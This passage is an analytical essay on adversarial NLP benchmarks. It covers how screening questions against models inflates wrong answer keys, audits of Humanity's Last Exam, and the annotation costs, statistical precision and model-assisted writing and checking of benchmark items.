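The screen marks a model's answer wrong when it differs from the recorded one. If the recorded answer is itself wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question goes forward. A contributor who records a wrong answer is therefore likely to beat the models at once, without the many rewrites that a question with a correct answer may need, and to take the result as proof that the question is good.

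Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers and that all of these passed the models. That would be 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 27%. In general, if *w* is the share of submissions with wrong answers, *b* the chance that such a submission passes and *a* the chance that a correctly answered one passes, then

share of wrong answers after screening = *wb* / (*wb* + (1 − *w*)*a*)

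As in ANLI, stronger models make the problem worse, because they lower *a* but not *b*. If *w* is still 5% and *b* is 1, but only 5% of the questions with correct answer keys pass, then 51% of the questions that pass have wrong answer keys. These errors are also harder to catch than bad labels in ANLI, which any careful reader could spot, because few people can check a claim about hummingbird tendons.

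Disagreement with models can be strong evidence that a benchmark's recorded answer is wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and examined 69 where the models' shared answer conflicted with the recorded one. The recorded answer was wrong in 63 cases, and the models' answer was right in 61. In a benchmark built only from questions like these, about nine in ten recorded answers would be wrong.

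### What the audits found

FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, audited the exam's biology and chemistry questions in 2025 with human experts and AI tools. It found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had checked.

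In a revised version of their paper, Phan and colleagues estimated expert disagreement at 15.4% for the public set. After FutureHouse's audit, they had experts review a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and found about 18% disagreement. They argue that several reviewers are necessary because one may know of an important paper that the others have missed. If a single dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, their figure would rise to 25%. Much of the gap between the two audits therefore comes from how they count disagreements, though 18% is still nearly one question in five. Phan and colleagues also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they would keep updating.

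In a larger audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions using expert review and repeated attempts by models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 (some only in the explanation), and could not settle the other 689.

One revised question is about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. The task is to give the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because computer chips can produce slightly different numbers for the same calculation. The auditors changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. A model that gave that answer would originally have been marked wrong. The auditors' answer is also disputable, since the original could be right about real hardware.

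The next table shows how the corrections affected scores on the exam's text-only questions. "Revised questions" are those whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected | Other questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
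| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

We can also estimate from the scores what share of the questions changed. Gemini gained 29.9 points on the revised questions and 7.8 on the whole exam, so the revised questions must make up about 7.8 / 29.9 = 26% of the total. The other three models' scores give the same share, and the last column is derived from it. Some revisions only fixed notation or wording, so not all of these questions had wrong answers.

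After correction, the revised questions were easier than the rest, especially for the weaker models. Grok got 43% of them right, compared with about 24% of the others. Selecting questions that models fail would produce this pattern, because a fairly easy question can pass a difficulty screen if its recorded answer is wrong. The corrections may also have favoured answers that models tend to give, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence. Lower scores on the other questions could also arise because they include the unsettled ones, some of which probably still have wrong answers.

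### How scores have risen

In the exam's first results, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. These scores were low by design, like BERT's zero on the first round of ANLI, because both models had been used to screen the questions. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are not good evidence of progress.

By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 40% on the original text questions and 48% on the corrected version. The rise is far too large to come from the screening effect alone. Errors in the answer key matter more as scores climb, because they penalise correct answers and could reward a model for memorising the wrong ones.

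In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam among its legacy tests.

### Missing knowledge or fragility?

Most of the exam's questions count as adversarial examples only if the person expected to answer them is a specialist in the right field. A model that fails the question about hummingbird tendons lacks knowledge that nearly everyone lacks, and its failure doesn't suggest that it would also fail a reworded easy question. By contrast, GPT-4 almost certainly knew who the president was when it answered "Russia" to a question about a president, so that error shows fragility.

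AdvQA does not completely isolate fragility, because some of its questions need expert knowledge and people often fail them too. One asks which country shares a language with its more populous northern neighbour but writes "ss" where the neighbour uses a letter resembling a Greek beta. Only a third of people correctly answered Switzerland, and none of the models did.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) returns to questions that almost anyone can answer. Google DeepMind released the benchmark in November 2026. It has 544 prompts in groups of four related tasks. The researchers chose tasks that are simple, familiar and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in the foreground that have no steam rising from them.

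The five best models answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and got four out of four right within a group 85.8% of the time on average. Kelly and colleagues treat the drop as a serious lack of reliability, but a model with the same single-try accuracy and independent mistakes would get four in a row right 85–92% of the time. The drop therefore reflects small error rates adding up over repeated use, rather than a separate weakness.

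Across all 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so simple text questions that fool the best models are now scarce. To find more, Google DeepMind opened a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

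## What annotation costs and how much data it buys

Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes and ended up with 2,500 questions, which works out to $200 per question. Once someone has written and checked a TextFlint rule, generating each new text with it costs almost nothing. The table compares these two with the other cases.

| Case | Examples | Human work per example | Known money or time | Checked by people |
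|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextAttack | as many as the user generates | none | computing only | none, unless the user does it |
| TextFlint | 6,903 rewritten datasets | none | about 300,000 ratings in all (est.) | 100 text pairs per rule and task |
| Brittlebench | 15 kinds of change to existing tests | none | about 300 GPU-hours of testing | 840 questions |
| AdvGLUE | 4,978 | 11–17 judgements per word-level item kept (est.) | $0.86–3.41 per word-level item kept (est.) | 65% |
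| Adversarial NLI | 169,265 | writing, and at least two checks if the model errs | 283 seconds of writing per verified error | all test items, about 19% overall |
| Beat the AI | 36,000 | writing a question that beats the model | $27,000 | 17% |
| Dynabench | 559,229 by 2022 | writing or editing a text | £16 an hour for hate speech writers | varies by task |
| Word-swapping experiment | 170 reviews per attacker | at least 15 versions of each review | $12.40 per worker, 28 minutes per review | all |
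| AdvQA | 182 | expert writing, editing and test answers | $1,100 in prizes | all |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | specialist writing and review | $500,000 in prizes | all, but not always in full |

*"Est." marks an estimate. The figures leave out the researchers' own time. A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor.*

Small sets can be expensive per item even at modest pay. The 43 workers in the word-swapping experiment earned a total of $533 and produced about 48 valid examples (28% of 170), or $11 per valid example, excluding the raters' pay. According to *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, the trivia experts behind AdvQA shared $1,100 in prizes, or $6 per question kept. That figure excludes pay for the crowd workers who answered the questions, who earned over $10 an hour.

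### The price of a human-written example

For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues spent about $27,000 on 36,000 questions, or $0.75 each. This includes training the workers and checking their questions.

The average combines training questions with development and test questions, which were checked more thoroughly. Each task paid $2.00 for up to five questions, so the writing cost at least $0.40 per question, or $14,400 for all 36,000. That leaves at most $12,600 for everything else. Three other people tried to answer each of the 6,000 development and test questions, while the 30,000 training questions got only spot checks. The researchers read about 11 tasks by a worker who had completed 100, and about 16 by one who had completed 1,000. If the whole $12,600 went to the 6,000 fully checked questions, each of those cost $0.40 + $2.10 = $2.50. A fully checked question therefore cost between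 $0.40 and $2.50.

For Adversarial NLI, the cost is known in time. Nie and colleagues report a mean of 282.9 seconds of writing per verified error, and the three test sets contain 3,200 of these:

3,200 × 282.9 s = 905,280 s ≈ 251 hours

At an assumed wage of $10 an hour, the writing would cost about $0.79 per test item. This estimate uses the mean writing time rather than the lower median of 156 seconds, because a budget has to cover the slow examples too.

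The 251-hour figure may be too low. The average passage took 5.7 tries, but only 9.5% of hypotheses became verified errors, so each verified error took about 10.5 tries. If the 283 seconds exclude passages on which the writer never succeeded, the real time could be nearly twice as long. Checking adds to this time. Verifiers checked about 1.95 apparent model errors for each one they confirmed, and each needed at least two judgements, so each test item took at least about four judgements.

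Nie and colleagues got many more examples per hour of writing than *Beat the AI* did, because they also kept the sentences that the model had labelled correctly and used them for training. Their full NLI dataset contains roughly 16,100 verified errors, which took about 1,270 hours to write at 283 seconds each. Writers in *Beat the AI* spent about 1,310 hours if they produced five questions per task. The NLI project released 169,000 examples, compared with 36,000 for *Beat the AI*.

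### The price of checking a program's output

AdvGLUE's attacks needed no writers, but its panel of crowd workers had to read several altered texts for each one kept. Wang and colleagues paid workers $0.40 for a practice batch of 20 SST-2 examples and $1.00 for a batch of 20 MNLI examples. For the main job, they used batches of ten and doubled the pay, but they do not specify whether it doubled per batch or per example.

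Suppose they doubled it per batch. An MNLI worker then earned $2.00 for ten judgements, or $0.20 each, and five workers judged every candidate:

5 × $0.20 = $1.00 per candidate

Of every 100 successful word-level attacks on MNLI, 19.25 reached the panel and 5.64 passed. The panel therefore read 3.41 candidates for each one it kept:

$1.00 × 19.25 / 5.64 = $3.41 per item kept

For SST-2, the same calculation gives $0.40 per candidate and $0.40 × 22.45 / 10.45 = $0.86 per item kept. The other three tasks fall in between.

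| Task | Pay per judgement | Candidates read per item kept | Cost per item kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | $0.08 | 2.15 | $0.86 |
| QQP | $0.10 | 3.09 | $1.54 |
| RTE | $0.20 | 2.37 | $2.37 |
| QNLI | $0.20 | 3.32 | $3.32 |
| MNLI | $0.20 | 3.41 | $3.41 |

*All figures are estimates for word-level attacks and assume that the doubled pay was per batch.*

At these prices, the 2,546 word-level test items cost about $6,000 to check, or $2.36 each on average. If Wang and colleagues instead doubled the pay per example, all the costs are half as much. The average is then $1.18, and an SST-2 item costs $0.43, less than the $0.75 average in *Beat the AI*.

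Checked machine output can therefore cost more than human writing. On the per-batch reading, an MNLI item in AdvGLUE cost $3.41, more than the highest estimate for a checked question in *Beat the AI* ($2.50). On the per-example reading, it cost $1.71, which may be more or less than a *Beat the AI* question. Part of AdvGLUE's price also paid for a stricter check, which required four votes out of five, while *Beat the AI* accepted a question if one reader in three gave a matching answer.

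Annotation cost depends as much on the kind of attack as on the wage. On MNLI, checking TextBugger examples, which are usually typos, cost about $1.53 per example kept. The four other attacks cost between $4.37 and $5.88 per example kept because the panel rejected most of their word swaps. A team spends less if its attack produces fewer invalid candidates, and it pays annotators nothing for examples that a program filters out beforehand.

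### What a larger test buys

A larger test gives a more precise score. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent items correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The 95% margin is about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. It indicates how far the score might be from the model's accuracy on an unlimited number of similar items.

| Items | Example | 95% margin at 50% accuracy |
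|---|---|---|
| 57 | AdvSQuAD items in AdvGLUE | 13 points |
| 182 | AdvQA | 7.3 points |
| 1,000 | Adversarial NLI, round 1 or 2 | 3.1 points |
| 2,500 | Humanity's Last Exam | 2.0 points |
| 1.5 million | TCAB | 0.08 points |

On AdvGLUE's 57 AdvSQuAD items, DeBERTa scored 54.4% and ELECTRA 52.6%. The difference is a single item, which is too small to show which model is better.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 checked MNLI items at $3.41 each would cost about $10,000 more and reduce the margin from 3.1 points to 1.5.

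Two models that take the same test are easier to compare than these margins suggest, because they face the same hard items. Let *b* be the share of items that only the first model gets right and *c* the share that only the second does. The standard error of the difference is then

√((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*)

Suppose *b* is 8% and *c* is 5% on 1,000 items. The first model leads by 3 points, with a margin of 2.2 points, so the lead is probably real. If each model had taken a separate set of 1,000 items, the margin would have been 4.4 points at around 50% accuracy, too wide to tell whether a 3-point lead was real.

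Adding items makes a benchmark score more precise but doesn't correct wrong labels. TCAB's 1.5 million attacks would give a score with a margin of error under a tenth of a percentage point, but in a sample of them, people agreed with the recorded label only 68% of the time. A model that always answered as those people did would therefore get a misleading score of about 68%.

### Why 80 versions of a text are not 80 texts

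The formula for the standard error assumes that items are independent. Automatic transformations break this assumption, because a model that fails on one version of a text often fails on others too.

Suppose a program makes *m* versions of each of *n* texts, and the model's results on any two versions of the same text have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average score is then larger than for independent items by a factor called the *design effect*:

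design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of items by this factor gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative:

effective size = *nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If the versions had nothing in common (ρ = 0), 80 versions of 1,000 texts would count as 80,000 items. If the model always got either every version of a text right or every version wrong (ρ = 1), they would count as 1,000. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the effective size is

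80,000 / (1 + 79 × 0.5) = 80,000 / 40.5 ≈ 1,975

The 79,000 added items therefore reduce the margin of error as much as 975 independent items would, from 3.1 points to 2.2. A set of 80,000 independent items would reduce it to about 0.3.

| Versions of each of 1,000 texts | Effective size, ρ = 0.5 | Effective size, ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,333 | 1,143 |
| 10 | 1,818 | 1,290 |
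| 80 | 1,975 | 1,328 |
| no limit | 2,000 | 1,333 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few versions. However many follow, the effective size cannot exceed *n*/ρ.

Results from Brittlebench suggest that these correlations are realistic. Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounted for about half of the variance in most open-weight models' answers and over a quarter for the commercial models. The rest comes from differences between questions, and its share of the variance is roughly ρ, the correlation between two versions of the same question. That implies a ρ of about 0.5 for most open-weight models and somewhat under 0.75 for the commercial ones.

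Correlation helps, however, in measuring how much a change lowers accuracy, because each text appears in both its original and altered form and its general difficulty cancels out. At about 50% accuracy, with ρ = 0.5, the margin of error on the drop is 3.1 points for 1,000 pairs, compared with 4.4 if the altered texts had come from 1,000 different originals. Extra versions also show which kinds of change lower accuracy most, but they are a poor substitute for new texts when the aim is a precise average score.

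### Questions written by a program

One way to reduce the cost of human writing is to train a program to imitate it. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* describes a program that picks a possible answer from a Wikipedia passage. BART, a text generator trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA questions, then writes a question to fit that answer. Six question-answering models try to answer it. If at least five give the intended answer, the program keeps the question unchanged. If fewer than five do but at least two models agree on an answer, the program keeps the question and records the answer they agree on. It discards all other questions.

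This produced 314,811 questions, nearly nine times as many as AdversarialQA contains. Before the final step, the researchers read 30 questions from each version of the generator. They judged 28 valid when the generator had learned from both datasets, but only 21 to 23 when it had learned from adversarial questions alone. Most of the invalid questions made sense but did not match their answers. With a sample of 30, a result of 28 is consistent with a true validity rate of about 79% to 98%.

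The six-model check suits training data better than test data because it removes many of the hard questions that an adversarial test needs. It keeps questions that five models answer correctly, and these are unlikely to be hard for a similar model.

The extra data halved how often people fooled the trained model, to 8.8% of the time. Adding another 1.5 million generated questions did not help further. The model's F1 on the three AdversarialQA tests changed by at most 0.6 points, and people fooled it more often, 12.3% of the time.

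A model that is harder to fool also makes the next round of human writing more expensive. The researchers paid $0.20 per question, plus $0.50 for each verified question that fooled the model. If people succeed with a share *r* of their questions, the writers' pay per success is

$0.20 / *r* + $0.50

This comes to about $1.64 at the earlier success rate of 17.6% and $2.77 at 8.8%. These figures exclude the checker's time, though an expert had to read only the questions that the model got wrong. In a sample of 50 questions that the model answered correctly, all were valid.

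### Suggestions for human writers

A program can also help people write questions. In *Models in the Loop*, a program that suggests questions, called a *generative annotation assistant*, made collecting verified errors about seven times faster. Bartolo and colleagues compared 20 ways of collecting questions, with and without the assistant, and gathered 2,000 checked training questions with each. The target model had trained on the generated questions described above.

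The assistant can offer the questions to which it assigns the highest probability, the ones the target model answers worst, or the ones the target model is least certain about. In some versions it also suggests the answer.

| Who is trying to fool the model? | Suggestions | Median time per question | Verified model error rate | Time per verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | none | 57.2 s | 0.63% | 192 min |
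| the writer | none | 61.5 s | 1.86% | 81 min |
| nobody | hardest questions | 55.6 s | 4.02% | 29 min |
| the writer | likeliest questions, with answers | 38.5 s | 5.63% | 16 min |
| the writer | hardest questions, with answers | 44.2 s | 9.46% | 11 min |

Bartolo and colleagues report that their assistant cut the time per question by 37% and raised the error rate more than fivefold, but these results come from different versions of it. The most likely suggestions saved the most time, while the hardest ones led to model errors most often. The last column is the best guide for a team that wants verified errors.

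At the pay rates from the earlier study, each verified error against this model would cost about $11.25 with an unaided writer and about $2.61 with a writer using the best assistant. These estimates are rough because the two studies may have paid different rates, and both exclude the cost of checking.

Annotators who received hard suggestions but weren't trying to fool a model found more than twice as many errors as unaided annotators who were trying to fool one. But their questions were worse training data. A model trained on them averaged 54.3 F1 on outside datasets, compared with 58.8 for one trained on the unaided adversarial questions. A high error rate makes test questions cheaper to collect, but it is a poor guide to how useful questions are for training.

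### Language models as writers

In the recent experiment with true and invented stories, Pfründer and colleagues paid people £9 an hour to rewrite a story so that it fooled a classifier. The median person took 26 minutes, so an attempt cost about £3.93. Of the 330 people, 37 failed attention checks and another 70 wrote the rewrites that raters found least faithful. If all 107 count as failures, about 35% of attempts succeeded, and each success cost about £11. Llama 3.3 did the same task, and the only cost was computing.

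Checking a rewrite cost much less than writing one. Raters earned about £1.43 for judging ten texts, so three ratings of one rewrite cost about 43 pence. When Llama writes the rewrite, these ratings account for almost all the spending on human labor.

However, the saving depends on what kind of example a team needs. Llama almost never made a true story look invented, so a benchmark it wrote alone would be cheap but would contain very few examples of that kind.

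The hardest generated test items also tend to be the least reliable. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a test, generated from published papers, of how well language models judge machine-learning research. Human reviewers concentrated on the items that the strongest models had failed, and weighting their results to match the full set gave an estimate that 86% of items were valid. Of the 88 reviewed items that at least two of three leading models had answered correctly, 82 (93%) were valid, so the rate for the rest must be below 86%. A team that keeps only the items that models fail, as adversarial benchmarks do, will end up with a higher proportion of faulty items and has to budget for more checking.

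### Language models as checkers

If checking is the main expense, a cheap and reliable model checker would save the most money. Models now compare well with crowd workers on ordinary texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how 13 language models, three doctoral students trained in political science and a group of crowd workers labelled the same texts from 14 published studies. The models agreed with the students substantially more often than the crowd workers did. The models also disagreed with the students more on texts where the students disagreed with one another, so a model does not settle ambiguous cases.

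*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested a task closer to AdvGLUE's, deciding whether a reworded text still means the same. It measures agreement by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If each judge says "same meaning" half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.64 means they agree on 82% of cases. On 150 examples, the automatic judge's kappa was 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, while the two people's kappa with each other was 0.63. The automatic judge agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other, but that level of agreement is a modest standard for deciding which items enter a benchmark.

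A cheaper compromise is to let people correct a model's labels, but the evidence on whether this saves time is mixed. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about a third less time to correct a model's labels than to label texts from scratch. They also agreed with each other slightly more when correcting, which may mean that the model's labels influenced them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama saved annotators no time, contrary to its prediction. The annotators who saw suggestions also had to rate them, which may have used up any time they gained.

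Adversarial examples are harder for a model to check than ordinary texts. They enter a benchmark because a model got them wrong, and a similar model checking them may make the same mistake and reject valid items. A model can also accept invalid items. In Brittlebench's check, the model that judged the altered questions accepted almost all of them, apparently including some that the experts rejected.

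A model could still reduce the number of candidates people have to read. Suppose it removes half of the MNLI candidates that AdvGLUE's panel would reject, but also a tenth of those the panel would keep. For every 100 successful attacks, the panel would read about 11.9 candidates instead of 19.3 and keep 5.1 instead of 5.6. The cost per item kept would fall by nearly a third, from $3.41 to about $2.34. The valid items lost might well be the hardest ones, so someone would still need to read a sample of what the model removed.
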